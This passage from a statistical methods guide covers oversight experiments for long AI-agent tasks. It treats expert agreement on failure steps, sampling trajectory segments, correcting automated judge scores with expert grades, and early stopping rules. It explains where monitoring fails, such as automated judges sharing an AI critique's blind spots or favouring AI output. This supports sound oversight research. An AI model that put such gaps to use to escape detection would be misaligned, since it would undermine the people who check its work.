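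The results for speed and confidence are also tentative, because the 95% interval for the effect on speed includes zero and the interval for confidence only just excludes it. Participants could use the web freely, and many redid the task themselves, which may have hidden some of the difference between the two displays. A judge wouldn't have time to redo an eight-hour task. Still, an aid that makes people faster and more confident without making them more accurate could do harm, so an oversight experiment should record the judge's confidence with each verdict.

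Graders who set reference verdicts can be misled in the same way. Rosset and colleagues had annotators grade web tasks, then showed them an AI verifier's verdict and reasons. The annotators changed 34 of their outcome verdicts, 31 of them from success to failure. One had approved a search for the cheapest used Porsche because the agent had set all the right filters, but the results showed a cheaper car. Some annotators may have deferred to the AI too readily, but the example still suggests that experts should check the result against the task before they follow the agent's reasoning.

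### Agreement about where things went wrong

Experts who read a full trajectory to find the step that caused a failure often disagree. In *LongRCA Bench* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026), 22 computer science graduate students read failed trajectories averaging 156 steps and looked for the earliest decisive error that the agent never repaired. In 310 pairs of independent annotations, the two annotators chose the same step 40.3% of the time and steps within five of each other 50.3% of the time. In 38.1% of pairs, their choices were more than 20 steps apart. They agreed more often on which agent or role was responsible (66.1% of the time).

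The annotators agreed 40.3% of the time. Two people choosing at random among 156 steps would almost never agree, so the annotators found real evidence. But if wrong choices rarely coincide, each annotator was right only about 63% of the time, so a single annotator would make a poor reference.

In *TRAJDEBUG*, Qi, Yin and colleagues (2026) asked three computer science undergraduates to mark every error in 50 failed trajectories. The students' agreement, measured by Fleiss' κ, was 0.538, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. They agreed even less (κ = 0.378) on whether the agent had later repaired an error.

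Some published figures are higher. On a separate set of trajectories, Qi and colleagues report a κ of 0.91 for the critical step in customer-service tasks and 0.67 in coding tasks. However, the annotators had seen suggestions from three AI models, and the coding figure leaves out the 24 trajectories (of 110) on which no two annotators chose the same step. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Failure as a Process*, report values from 0.78 to 0.94 for several labels, but their annotators also started from an AI draft, and people who correct the same draft can agree because they leave the same mistakes in place.

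Rahman and colleagues report a κ of 0.73 for locating the first mistake. Their trajectories were much shorter than those in *LongRCA Bench*, and finding the first mistake may be easier than finding the one that decided the outcome. It's unclear which difference matters more.

Annotators also seem to agree less about the quality of the process than about the outcome. In a study by Rosset and colleagues, two annotators graded each of 106 web tasks. Their κ was 0.57 for whether the agent achieved the user's goal and 0.45 for whether it had worked properly. When the researchers derived the process verdict from rubric scores instead, κ was 0.36. The annotators disagreed about the outcome of 22 tasks and the process of 29. This gap of seven tasks could be due to chance, although judging a process plausibly leaves more room for opinion.

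For these reasons, an oversight experiment should not score judges on whether they name the same step as the reference expert. In the hospital analysis, one judge might point to the step that dropped the 600 patients and another to the later step where the agent ignored the falling row count, and both would have found the fault. Judges can instead describe the fault, and someone who doesn't know their oversight condition can decide whether the description matches the reference.

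### Sampling segments with known probabilities

Experts can read a random sample of segments when full trajectories are too expensive to grade. Researchers first divide each trajectory into segments that cover everything and don't overlap. The unit can be hard to choose because a single delegation to another agent may contain many tool calls. Huang and colleagues' annotation software offers only the finest steps for labelling, so that nobody grades the same work twice. Suppose the trajectory in the hospital analysis has 150 steps, which the researchers divide into 30 segments of five steps, and each segment takes six minutes to read.

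The researchers then give every segment a nonzero probability of selection, record it and let a computer draw the sample. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) recommends random human audits as the default when the budget allows, because their validity depends on a draw that the evaluator controls. Experts should not replace a dull segment with a more interesting one, because the selection probabilities would then be unknown.

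Finally, experts grade each sampled segment, and the researchers divide each grade by that segment's probability of selection. If *y* is 1 for a bad segment and 0 for a sound one, and π is the probability, the estimated number of bad segments is

the sum of *y*/π over the sampled segments.

Under inverse-probability weighting, a graded segment that had a 10% chance of selection counts ten times, once for itself and nine times for similar segments that nobody read. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) traces the method to a 1952 paper by Horvitz and Thompson.

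The estimate is right on average but can be useless for a single episode. If one of the 30 segments is bad and each has a 10% chance of selection, experts will miss the bad segment 90% of the time and estimate that there are none. The other 10% of the time, they will find it and estimate that there are ten. To find it 80% of the time, they would have to read 80% of the segments.

Experts are more likely to find a bad segment when there are several. With five bad segments and independent draws, they find at least one 41% of the time (1 − 0.9⁵). But five bad steps may fall in fewer than five segments. Rahman and colleagues found that after a correct step, the next one was wrong 3% of the time in software tasks and 5% in computer-use tasks, compared with 40% and 58% after a wrong step. Five bad steps in a row would fall into only one or two of the hospital segments, which lowers the chance of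 finding any of them to between 10% and 19%.

Segment sampling works better for measuring how common faults are across a whole study. Forty episodes contain 1,200 segments, and reading a sample of 120 segments takes 12 hours, compared with 120 hours for all of them. If 5% of all segments have faults, the standard error of the estimated share is about 1.9 percentage points, which is precise enough to distinguish an agent with faults in 5% of segments from one with faults in 15%.

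### Random, stratified and suspicion-weighted samples

Researchers can often guess where the faults are. Suppose a quick scan of the 1,200 segments flags 200, for example because they contain a deletion or an error message. Of the 60 bad segments, 45 are among the 200 flagged and 15 are among the other 1,000. The table compares several ways to choose 120 segments, assuming that experts recognise every bad segment they read.

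| Sampling rule | Flagged segments read | Other segments read | Bad segments found on average | Standard error of the estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple random | About 20 | About 100 | 6 | 23 |
| Stratified, with 10% of each group | 20 | 100 | 6 | 21 |
| Moderately weighted towards suspicion | 50 | 70 | 12 | 17 |
| Strongly weighted towards suspicion | 100 | 20 | 23 | 28 |
| Flagged segments only | 120 | 0 | 27 | No valid estimate of the total |

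Stratified sampling fixes in advance how many segments come from each group, so no group is over-represented by chance, but here it helps only a little. Moderate weighting towards suspicious segments doubles the number of faults found and gives the most precise estimate. Strong weighting finds more faults but estimates their total less precisely, because each bad segment sampled from the larger group now counts 50 times.

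*The AI Disclosure Paradox* (2026), a study of company filings, shows how unequal the weights can become. People checked 120 of 223 passages that an AI model had marked as positive, but only 59 of 1,740 that no model had marked as positive. Taken by itself, this sample would give each checked passage a weight of about 2 in the first group and 29 in the second. If just one of the 59 turned out to be positive, the overall estimate could change considerably.

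*Don't Match the Noise* (2026) warns that concentrating an audit on informative cases biases the results if the analysis ignores the sampling rule. In the moderately weighted sample, 12 of 120 segments are bad, so an unweighted estimate would put the fault rate at 10%, twice the true rate. When some sampling probabilities are very small, researchers can divide the weighted sum by the sum of the weights instead of the known number of segments. *Robust-by-Design Distributional Learning from Contaminated Samples* (2026) suggests these "Hájek weights" but notes that they generally give up exact unbiasedness. A simpler precaution is to avoid very small sampling probabilities.

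Weighting the sample toward suspicious segments also helps only if the suspicions are accurate. In Rahman and colleagues' safety audit, a keyword scan missed 77% of unsafe actions. If the scan in the example missed the same share of bad segments, moderate weighting would give a standard error of 25, slightly worse than simple random sampling, and strong weighting would give 47.

*The Delegation Blind Spot* (2026) reports a similar problem in simulated audits of 4,000 records. In one deliberately difficult scenario, the outcomes had changed in a way that the visible records did not reveal. Sampling more heavily where errors had been common produced estimates with a typical error 15% larger than under uniform sampling. The 95% intervals for these estimates contained the true value only 89% of the time, compared with 94% for uniform sampling. Researchers who test a new agent face a similar risk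 if they choose segments based on an older agent's mistakes.

*How GUI Agents Fail* reports a large stratified audit of AI-generated labels in its benchmark, GraceBench. Zhang, Liang and colleagues grouped 3,042 phone-app trajectories by model, type of instruction and app scenario, then drew at least one at random from each group. The 313 selected trajectories contained 3,487 transitions between screens, 10.03% of the total. Human experts saw five images of each transition but not the AI's labels, the model's identity or the final outcome. Agreement (κ) between the AI and the experts ranged from 0.77 to 0.87 across four kinds of label.

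Because the researchers sampled whole trajectories, experts could grade loops and recoveries, which span several steps. But neighbouring transitions tend to resemble each other, so with about 11 transitions per trajectory and an intracluster correlation of 0.1, the 3,487 transitions would carry only as much information as about 1,730 independent ones. An audit of this size is realistic for brief screen changes, but at six minutes per segment it would take 349 hours and use $52,000 of the $60,000 budget.

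### Questions that segments can't answer

Many faults aren't visible within one segment. Qi and colleagues sorted critical errors by what they contradicted. In customer-service tasks, 52% contradicted the task instruction, 46% something earlier in the trajectory, and only 1.3% something within the same step. In coding tasks, the figures were 73%, 24% and 2.5%. The annotators agreed only moderately on these categories, so the exact split is uncertain. Still, graders should always see the instruction alongside a segment, and they will miss many conflicts with earlier steps unless they also see the relevant history.

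In the example of the missing patients, the segment that merges two tables can look correct by itself, and the final calculation can be correct for the patients who remain. An expert sees the problem by comparing the number of patients before and after the merge, but the two counts may be 80 steps apart. Omissions are even harder to catch, because no segment contains the check that the agent should have made but didn't.

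A bad segment also doesn't mean the episode failed. In the 50 trajectories that Qi and colleagues examined closely, the agent later repaired 62% of the noncritical errors. Rahman and colleagues found that agents still solved the task in 30.5% of runs with at least one mistake. About 43% of failed runs had no single turning point. Segment grades can estimate how often an agent makes mistakes, but they can't replace a verdict on the whole episode.

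There is also no single best part of the trajectory to read. Zhao and colleagues found that the decisive error in failed coding runs came at a median of step 7, with the first visible sign of trouble around step 16. Qi and colleagues found that critical errors often came in the middle or later, after the agent had gathered information. In *LongRCA Bench*, a median of 48 steps followed the root cause. Reading only the end is especially risky, because 84% of the failed software and computer-use runs in Rahman and colleagues' data ended on a step that looked correct.

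### Reading the artifact first

In two-stage reading, experts first read every final artifact, which takes less time than reading full trajectories. They mark some artifacts as doubtful, under a rule that the researchers wrote in advance. They then read the full trajectory of every doubtful episode and of a random subset of the others. The random subset is essential because experts won't mark an artifact as doubtful if its fault is well hidden.

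Suppose experts read 40 reports and mark eight as doubtful. They read the trajectories of those eight and of eight more, drawn at random from the other 32. They find disqualifying faults in four of the doubtful episodes and in one of the random ones. Each episode in the random subset represents four, so the estimated number of faulty episodes is

4 + (1 × 4) = 8,

or 20% of the total. Without weights, five faults in 16 trajectories would suggest 31%. Reading only the doubtful episodes would have revealed four faults, or 10%.

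The reading takes 88 hours instead of 160 and saves $10,800, but the estimate of faulty episodes is rough. The Wilson interval for one fault in eight is 2% to 47%, so the total could be from about 5 to 19. Reading 16 of the 32 unsuspicious trajectories instead of 8 would cost another $3,600 and narrow the range.

Two-stage reading is less suitable for comparing oversight conditions. At these rates, a reference verdict costs $330 on average, so the budget covers 55 paired episodes instead of 44. But finding a hidden fault in the trajectory of a randomly chosen episode reverses both judges' scores, and that correction counts four times. If one in eight unsuspicious reports hides such a fault, the minimum detectable effect is about 31 points, compared with 23 when experts read every trajectory. A better way to save money is for experts to set a full reference verdict only when the two judges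 disagree, as described earlier. The minimum detectable effect is then 19 points.

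## Using automated scores to stretch a few expert grades

An AI model can grade hundreds of episodes for much less than experts would charge, but its grades may be too generous or too harsh. In a two-phase design, the model grades all *N* episodes, experts grade a random *n* of them, and the researchers use the expert grades to correct the model's average.

### Correcting the automated average

Suppose a research group has 400 episodes and wants to know what share of them is acceptable. The automated judge accepts 300 (75%). Experts grade a random 40 and accept 28 (70%), while the automated judge accepts 32 of the same 40 (80%). Its acceptance rate in the sample is 10 points higher than the experts', so the simplest correction lowers the 75% to 65%.

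The general formula is

estimate = *E* + λ(*S* − *s*),

where *E* is the experts' average grade in the sample, *s* is the average automated score for the same episodes and *S* is the average automated score for all episodes. Setting λ to 1 gives the 65% above, and setting it to 0 ignores the automated scores and gives 70%. The best λ is the slope of the line that predicts expert grades from automated scores, as Eyre and Madras (2024), in *Regression for the Mean*, explain. If the experts accepted 27 of the 32 episodes that the automated judge accepted and one of the eight it rejected, the slope is 27/32 − 1/8, or 0.72, and the estimate is 66%.

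Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced the method to machine learning in 2023 as prediction-powered inference. *No Free Lunch* (Mani, Xu and colleagues, 2025) notes that survey statisticians already had the difference estimator, which is equivalent when λ = 1, and the generalised regression estimator, which is equivalent when λ is fitted.

With the best λ, the variance of the estimate is approximately

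σ²((1 − R²)/*n* + R²/*N*),

where σ² is the variance of the expert grades and R² is the share of their variation that the automated score predicts. For a single score, R² is the squared correlation between the scores and the grades. The predictable part of the variation averages out over all *N* episodes, and the rest only over the *n* that experts graded.

With *n* = 40, *N* = 400 and R² = 0.4, the variance is σ²(0.6/40 + 0.4/400), or 0.016σ². Without automated scores, it would take about 62 expert grades, rather than 40, to get the same variance. In the example, where R² is 0.39, using automated scores cuts the standard error from 7.2 to 5.8 percentage points.

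| R² | Value of 40 expert grades with 80 episodes scored | With 400 scored | With unlimited episodes scored |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 42 | 44 | 44 |
| 0.2 | 44 | 49 | 50 |
| 0.4 | 50 | 62 | 67 |
| 0.6 | 57 | 87 | 100 |
| 0.8 | 67 | 143 | 200 |

The gain can disappear if the group has to pay for the extra episodes. Suppose it has $60,000 to estimate an agent's success rate, each run costs $100, each reference verdict costs $600, automated scoring is almost free and R² is 0.4. If the group grades every episode it runs, it can afford 85. If it runs 400 episodes, it can afford only 33 reference verdicts, which combined with the automated scores give about the same precision as 52 verdicts alone. The best split is about 150 runs and 75 verdicts, equivalent to 94 verdicts alone. If the group already had the 400 episodes, it could spend the whole budget on 100 verdicts, equivalent to 143.

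### Why agreement is not R²

GDPval has an automated grader, based on GPT-5, that compares an AI's deliverable with a professional's. Patwardhan and colleagues count matching grades as full agreement, grades where only one is a tie as half agreement, and opposite grades as none. By this measure, the grader agreed with experts 66% of the time, and experts agreed with one another 71%. The grader did worse on the work of capable OpenAI models, possibly because AI models tend to favour their own output. It could not reliably grade 12 of the 220 tasks, so Patwardhan and colleagues left those out, and they do not consider it a full substitute for experts.

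The five-point gap is a poor guide to how many expert grades the automated grader could save, because agreement can be high when R² is zero. If 80% of episodes are acceptable, a judge that accepts every episode agrees with the experts 80% of the time but doesn't help identify the faulty ones. Conversely, a judge that marks every report exactly 20 points too low never agrees with the experts, but its R² is 1 and the correction removes all of its error.

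For yes-or-no grades that split evenly, with errors equally common in both directions, the correlation is twice the agreement rate minus one. Squaring that gives GDPval's grader an R² of about 0.10, though this rough conversion ignores ties. If the grader scored 400 episodes, 40 expert grades would give as precise an estimate as 44 would alone. Even a second human expert would have an R² of only 0.17, because much of the variation in one expert's grades is unpredictable noise. If the grader's errors are independent of the experts', its R² against a reference that was always right would be about 0.24, and 40 verdicts from that reference would give as precise an estimate as 51 would alone.

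Even an R² of 0.10 can be useful when expert grades are expensive. In the running example, getting the same benefit from more reference verdicts would take four of them and cost $2,400, so scoring 400 existing episodes is worthwhile if it costs less than about $6 per episode. Kim (2026) also argues in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* that high agreement is not required. Arawjo is stricter, recommending an R² of at least 0.4 and advising against automated judges below about 0.2, where the gain may not justify the effort of setting one up.

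Published results vary widely. *ClawTrack* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.91 between an AI grader and the average of three experts, which corresponds to an R² of 0.83. But those scores were for single turns of an agent's work, graded with detailed rubrics, which is easier than deciding whether eight hours of work is acceptable. *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2 agreed with human preferences between AI answers 68% of the time. In *The RAT* (2026), adding 5,000 automated judgements to 200 human ones narrowed a confidence interval only from 9.4 to 8.0 percentage points, about as much as 76 more human judgements would have. The gain was small because the automated judge accepted too many wrong answers.

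Better rubrics may raise R². *LH-Bench* (Gupta and Chandwani, 2026) found that expert-written rubrics raised agreement among three AI judges of long agent runs from κ = 0.46 to 0.60. However, AI judges can also agree because they make the same mistakes, so only a comparison with expert grades would show whether R² rose too. When the automated judge is no more accurate than the agent it grades, the correction can save at most half of the expert grades, according to a result by Dorner and colleagues cited in *Optimal Labelling Designs for Sequential Decisions on Language Model Updates* (Zhou, Xie and Liu, 2026).

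*ALTRA-TEST* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) tested whether annotators would still agree about as well if an AI model supplied one of the annotations for each item. Under the default setup, 71 of 201 combinations of model and dataset passed. A model that fails this test can still be useful for two-phase estimation, which doesn't replace experts entirely.

### How many expert grades a study needs

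Kim's method starts from *n*\*, the number of expert grades the study would need without automated scores. Setting the two variances equal and solving for *n* gives

*n* = (1 − R²) / (1/*n*\* − R²/*N*).

If *n*\* is 200, R² is 0.7 and the automated judge scores 2,000 episodes, the study needs 65 expert grades. That number can't fall below *n*\*(1 − R²), which is 60 here, however many episodes the automated judge scores. Kim uses a "doubly robust" estimator. It remains valid even when the automated predictions are poor, because the researchers set each episode's chance of expert grading.

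The required number of expert grades depends heavily on R². If the researchers plan for 0.7 and the true value is 0.5, their 65 grades are equivalent to only 126 instead of 200. Kim recommends planning with a deliberately low value or checking a range.

The automated judge may also predict expert grades well on some kinds of episode and badly on others. In Kim's example, there are 500 episodes of each of two kinds, with R² values of 0.8 and 0.3, and *n*\* is again 200. The most efficient split needs 94 expert grades, 33 for the first kind and 61 for the second. Grading the same share of both would take about 101. Savings from this kind of stratified sampling reach 12.9% when the R² values are 0.8 and 0.1, but barely exceed 2% when they are 0.6 and 0.3. A poor split can add far more grades than a good one saves. Grading 150 episodes of the first kind and 45 of the second would also meet the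 target, but takes more than twice as many grades as the most efficient split.

Researchers don't need to fit λ if they sort the episodes into bins by automated score. Experts grade the same share of each bin, and the researchers average the grades, weighting each bin by its size. In the earlier example, experts would grade 30 of the 300 accepted episodes and 10 of the 100 rejected ones.

Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores*, tested this on three sets of human preferences and on 19 question-answering systems. With ten bins, the best possible linear correction lowered the mean squared error by only a further 1% to 5%, because the bins had already captured most of the useful information in the scores. They also tried grading more answers in bins where the automated judge's confidence appeared low. This halved the error for one system but raised it by 72%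 for another, where the judge gave near-certain scores to answers that people often rejected. Sampling every bin at the same rate is therefore a safer start. With only 40 expert grades, a few bins are probably better than ten.

### Automated reference verdicts in an oversight experiment

Automated scores can replace some of the experts' reference grading. People still judge every episode under the conditions being compared, and researchers provisionally score each verdict against an automated reference. Experts then set reference verdicts for a random share of the episodes, and the researchers use those verdicts to correct the measured difference between conditions.

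One expert verdict corrects the scores under both conditions in a paired study, but an unpaired study needs a separate random sample of expert grades for each condition. Arawjo recommends at least 30 grades per condition, which is more than the 29 episodes per condition in the unpaired $60,000 study.

Even in the paired study, replacing some expert grades with automated ones can reduce statistical power, though it lowers the cost per episode. If experts give reference verdicts only on the 30% of episodes where the two judges disagree, the budget covers 64 episodes and the minimum detectable effect is 19 points. If experts grade only half of those disputed episodes, and an automated reference that is right on 80% of disputed episodes grades the rest, the average cost per episode drops from $928 to $838 and the budget covers 71 episodes. But the minimum detectable effect rises to 23 points,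 because the automated reference's errors add more noise than the seven extra episodes remove.

At these prices, skipping any expert verdicts would be worthwhile only if the automated reference were right on at least about 95% of disputed episodes. The threshold is this high because expert verdicts cost only $180 on average, while the human judgements and the agent run cost $748 per episode. If each expert verdict cost $2,400, because two experts each had to redo the eight-hour task, the threshold would fall to about 86%.

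### Why the human judge has to stay

When an experiment studies human oversight, an automated score can't replace the human judges' verdicts. Researchers run such an experiment to learn whether people notice a fault, trust a misleading critique or give up after an hour, and an AI judge may differ from people in all of these respects.

Some researchers use AI "digital twins" to predict how each participant would have responded under the other condition. *AI-Assisted Variance Reduction in Randomized Experiments* (Arbour, Ben-Michael and colleagues, 2026) shows that the resulting estimate is biased unless the predictions are right on average. In an oversight experiment, researchers could check this only by collecting the human verdicts that the predictions were meant to replace.

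The scores can still serve as covariates, measurements that help explain the results without replacing them. For example, an AI model could estimate how hard each episode is to judge. If one condition happens to get easier episodes, a regression that includes these estimates adjusts for the difference. If the estimates don't predict the judges' scores, their fitted coefficient is close to zero and the result barely changes. Otherwise, the adjustment multiplies the variance by about 1 − ρ², where ρ is the correlation between the estimates and the judges' scores. If ρ² is 0.2, the unpaired study's minimum detectable effect falls from 37 to 33 points.

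That may be optimistic for right-or-wrong verdicts. Arbour and colleagues cite a review of 50 biomedical trials in which covariates reduced the variance of yes-or-no outcomes by a median of only 5%. Lowe, Sales and Gagnon-Bartsch (2026), in *Leveraging Large Language Models to Improve Precision in Randomized Controlled Trials*, found larger gains when the model was given text. In the best case, in an experiment on how often scientific papers are cited, scores based on the abstracts improved precision as much as increasing the sample by nearly 50%.

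Lowe and colleagues also found that how researchers ask for predictions matters. When they asked a model whether each defendant in a group would reoffend, it predicted that none would, so its predictions were useless as a covariate. Asking which of two defendants was more likely to reoffend gave useful scores. An oversight study could similarly ask which of two episodes would be harder to judge. The model should not see the critique or the human verdict, because adjusting for a score that already reflects the critique could remove part of the critique's effect.

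In a paired study, adjusting for an episode's difficulty changes nothing because both conditions cover the same episodes. Adjusting for a covariate that describes the judges, such as their scores on a short test, can still help.

### When the automated judge shares the critique's blind spots

Suppose 10% of the episodes contain a fault that both the AI critique and the automated reference miss. Judges find it 50% of the time when working alone, but only 20% of the time with the critique. The critique lowers their accuracy on these episodes by 30 points, but appears to raise it by 30 points when they are scored against the automated reference, because missing the fault then counts as correct. If the critique makes no difference elsewhere, its true effect over all episodes is −3 points and the measured effect is +3.

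Correcting the scores with expert grades from a random sample of episodes removes this bias on average. But if experts grade 40 episodes, only about four would have the fault. If the automated reference is right everywhere else, the correction averages −6 points with a standard error of 7, so the critique could still look helpful in a single study. An automated judge from a different developer than the critique might share fewer of its mistakes, although different models can still miss the same fault.

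The correction is needed even when the automated judge agrees closely with people. In one of Arawjo's simulations with yes-or-no grades, an automated judge agreed with people at κ = 0.81, but tests on its uncorrected scores gave false alarms about 37% of the time.

No correction helps if the experts make the same mistake as the automated judge, so experts should grade before seeing the judge's score or reasoning. Kim also cautions that the method doesn't fix unreliable human grades.

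### When few grades show how good the automated judge is

A small sample gives only a rough estimate of R². If 15 pilot grades give an estimate of 0.4, the 95% interval runs from about 0.03 to 0.75. With 40 grades, it runs from about 0.16 to 0.62. These intervals are approximate for yes-or-no grades. Collecting more automated scores doesn't narrow the intervals, because R² can only be estimated from episodes that experts have graded.

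A fitted λ has the same problem. Mani and colleagues show that for normally distributed grades, the fitted version beats a plain average of expert grades only if the correlation exceeds 1/√(*n* − 2). With 40 grades, the correlation must exceed 0.16, an R² of less than 0.03. The greater concern is that the confidence interval is too narrow when it is calculated as if the fitted λ were known. In one of their tests with 20 grades, intervals meant to contain the true value 95% of the time did so only 87% of the time.

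Researchers can fit λ on half of the expert grades, apply it to the other half, then swap the halves and average the results. This removes the bias from using the same grades twice, but λ is noisier because each fit uses fewer grades. Eyre and Madras instead use ridge regression, which pulls λ towards zero when data are scarce. Researchers should also tune the automated judge's instructions on separate episodes. If they adjust the instructions until the scores match the 40 expert grades, the judge will look better on those grades than it is.

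### When experts don't grade a random sample

The correction assumes that the expert-graded episodes are representative of the rest. That assumption would not hold in the study by Pisupati and colleagues, where annotators reviewed only trajectories in which an AI judge had flagged at least one error. Their grades can't show how many faulty trajectories the AI judges missed.

Correcting the estimate with such grades can make it worse. Suppose that 45 of the 300 episodes the automated judge accepted are faulty, and ten of the 100 it rejected are sound. The true share of acceptable episodes is then 66%. If experts grade 40 episodes, all from the rejected group, and find four sound, the automated judge appears to underestimate the share by 10 points. The simple correction adds those 10 points, raising the estimate from 75% to 85% when it should have fallen to 66%.

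Experts can still grade a larger share of the rejected episodes if they also grade a random sample of the accepted ones and the researchers weight the grades, as described for segments.

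## Stopping a study early without misleading results

Researchers can also save expert time by ending a study once its result is clear. If an AI critique helps judges a lot, 22 of the 44 paired episodes may be enough to show it. But researchers who check the results repeatedly and stop as soon as one is significant will often report an effect that doesn't exist.

If the critique has no effect, researchers who look at the data at five evenly spaced points and test at the 5% level each time will get a false alarm 14.2% of the time, according to the University of Washington's *Interim Monitoring* (2023), a lecture on clinical trials. The rate is 8.3% with two looks and 19.3% with ten, because each look is another opportunity for a significant result to occur by chance. Five independent tests would have a rate of 22.6%, but the rate for five looks is lower because successive looks share most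 of their data. Researchers who add ten episodes because the result just missed significance also raise their false alarm rate, even if they never planned a second look.

### Fixing the looks in advance

In a group-sequential plan, researchers choose the number of looks at the data before the study starts and use a stricter threshold than usual at each look. Pocock's 1977 plan uses the same threshold every time. With two looks, the test statistic must exceed 2.178 (p < 0.0294) instead of the usual 1.96. O'Brien and Fleming's 1979 plan requires 2.796 at the first look and 1.977 at the second. Both plans keep the overall false-alarm rate at 5%.

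The two plans are easier to compare when their thresholds are counted in discordant episodes, where exactly one of the two verdicts is right. If 30% of episodes are discordant, there will be about seven by episode 22 and 13 by episode 44. The O'Brien–Fleming plan requires one condition to be right in about seven more discordant episodes than the other at either look. Pocock's plan requires a lead of about six at the first look and eight at the second.

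The University of Washington notes that Pocock came to recommend against his own plan. Its strict final threshold reduces power, and early results can be unreliable because staff are still learning the protocol. A final p-value of 0.04 is also not significant under Pocock's plan, although it would have been without the interim look. *Group Sequential Designs Applied in Psychological Research* (Weigl and Ponocny, 2020) demonstrates a compromise between the two plans that raises the maximum sample for a two-look study only from 170 people to 176.

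The savings from stopping early depend on whether the effect is real. The textbook chapter *Sequential methods and trial protocols* compares three-look plans with 90% power. If the effect is as large as planned, the average study needs 72% of the usual sample under Pocock's plan and 80% under O'Brien and Fleming's. If there is no effect, the average study needs 114% under Pocock's plan and 101% under O'Brien and Fleming's, because most studies run to their maximum sample, which is slightly larger than usual.

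### A look after 22 episodes

Each episode in the paired study takes about 8.3 expert hours, 4.3 for the two judgements and 4 for the reference verdict. Stopping at episode 22 therefore saves 183 hours and about $29,700.

With only about seven discordant episodes, the mid-p test is again safer than the normal approximation. The study can stop early only if the test's p-value is below 0.0294 under Pocock's plan or 0.0052 under O'Brien and Fleming's.

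Pocock's plan therefore stops the study if the discordant episodes split 6–0, a difference of 27 percentage points over the 22 episodes. If one discordant episode goes the other way, the split must be at least 8–1. The O'Brien–Fleming plan requires a split of 8–0, a difference of 36 points, or at least 11–1 if one episode goes the other way. The table shows how often each plan would stop the study.

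| True gain | Discordant episodes | Chance of stopping, Pocock | Chance of stopping, O'Brien–Fleming | Average hours saved, Pocock | Average hours saved, O'Brien–Fleming |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 points | 50% | 75% | 46% | 137 | 84 |
| 23 points | 30% | 34% | 11% | 63 | 21 |
| 10 points | 30% | 6% | 1% | 10 | 2 |

If the effect is small, the study almost always continues, and the interim look has cut some of its statistical power. Under Pocock's plan, the chance of detecting a 10-point gain falls from about 23% to 20%, and the minimum detectable effect rises from 23 to 24 points. Restoring the lost power would take about five more episodes, which cost $6,740. The O'Brien–Fleming plan barely changes either figure, so it is the better choice for a group that can't exceed $60,000, though it will rarely save much unless the critique is extremely helpful.

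### Stopping for futility

Researchers can also stop a study when a significant result has become unlikely. Suppose the critique has no lead after 22 episodes. The study then has only about a 21% chance of reaching significance by episode 44 even if the true effect is 23 points, and about a 3% chance if it is 10 points.

A simple futility rule stops the study at episode 22 unless the critique is ahead. If the critique has no effect, 58% of studies would stop there, which saves an average of 106 expert hours. If it adds 23 points, only about 2% would stop. If it adds 10 points, about a quarter would stop, although most of those would not have found a significant effect anyway. For this budget, the futility rule is likely to save more time than a rule for stopping on success, unless the researchers have good reason to expect a very large effect.

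Stopping for futility doesn't show that the critique is useless. With 22 episodes and no observed difference, the 95% interval still extends about 23 points in each direction.

### Wald's test after every observation

In the 1940s, Abraham Wald developed a test that researchers can apply after every observation. It compares two specific hypotheses, for example that the critique has no effect, so half of the discordant episodes favour it, or that it helps enough that 80% do.

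The test tracks the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the results under the second hypothesis divided by their probability under the first. Each discordant episode that favours the critique multiplies the ratio by 0.8/0.5, or 1.6, and each one against it multiplies the ratio by 0.2/0.5, or 0.4. For a 5% false-alarm rate and 80% power, the researchers stop and conclude that the critique helps if the ratio reaches 0.8/0.05, or 16, and that it doesn't if the ratio falls to 0.2/0.95, or about 0.21. The study could therefore stop after six discordant episodes if all of them favour the critique, or after two if both go against it.

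Wald's formulas give an average of about ten discordant episodes if the 80% hypothesis is true and six if there is no effect. If 30% of episodes are discordant, those averages correspond to about 33 and 20 episodes in total. A one-sided test with a fixed sample and similar error rates needs about 53 episodes in total.

Wald's sequential probability ratio test needs no more observations on average than any other test with the same error rates when one of the two hypotheses is true. However, *Understanding Group Sequential Testing* points out that Wald's test has no maximum sample size, so it might continue indefinitely. A group with a fixed budget must cap the sample size, which reduces the test's power. Frequent testing is also a practical burden, according to Weigl and Ponocny.

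### Betting against the null hypothesis

An anytime-valid test keeps the false-alarm rate at or below 5% no matter when or why the researchers stop, even if they run out of money. One way to build such a test is to bet against the null hypothesis that the critique has no effect. Under that hypothesis, discordant episodes are like fair coin flips, as *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) explains for paired experiments.

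The researchers start with an imaginary $1. Before each discordant result, they bet part of their money, at even odds, that it will favour the critique. Under the null hypothesis, each discordant result is equally likely to go either way, so no betting strategy makes money on average. By Ville's inequality (1939), the chance of ever reaching $20 is then at most one in 20. Researchers who reach $20 can therefore reject the null hypothesis at the 5% level.

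If they always bet 60% of their money, a win multiplies it by 1.6 and a loss by 0.4, the same factors as in Wald's test.

| Discordant episode | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favours the critique? | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Money | $1.60 | $2.56 | $1.02 | $1.64 | $2.62 | $4.19 | $6.71 | $10.74 | $17.18 | $27.49 |

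The study can stop at the tenth discordant episode, which would come at about episode 33. This bet can only detect a benefit. To detect harm as well, the researchers would bet half the dollar on each direction and then need more evidence to reach $20.

Being able to stop at any time reduces a test's power. In the earlier example, where 11 discordant episodes favoured the critique and three went against it, the mid-p value was 0.035. The same results leave the bettor with about $11, which isn't enough to reject the null hypothesis. The order also matters, because if the first seven discordant episodes had all favoured the critique, the bettor would have reached $20 and stopped before losing any bets.

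The best bet size depends on how strongly the results favour the critique. Betting 60% is ideal if 80% of discordant episodes favour it, but if only 60% do, the same bet tends to lose money even though the critique helps. The best bet is then 20%, and reaching $20 would typically take about 150 discordant episodes, or 500 episodes in total. Researchers who don't know the effect size in advance can divide the starting dollar among bets of many sizes, as Zhou and colleagues do.

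### Savings on benchmarks in 2026

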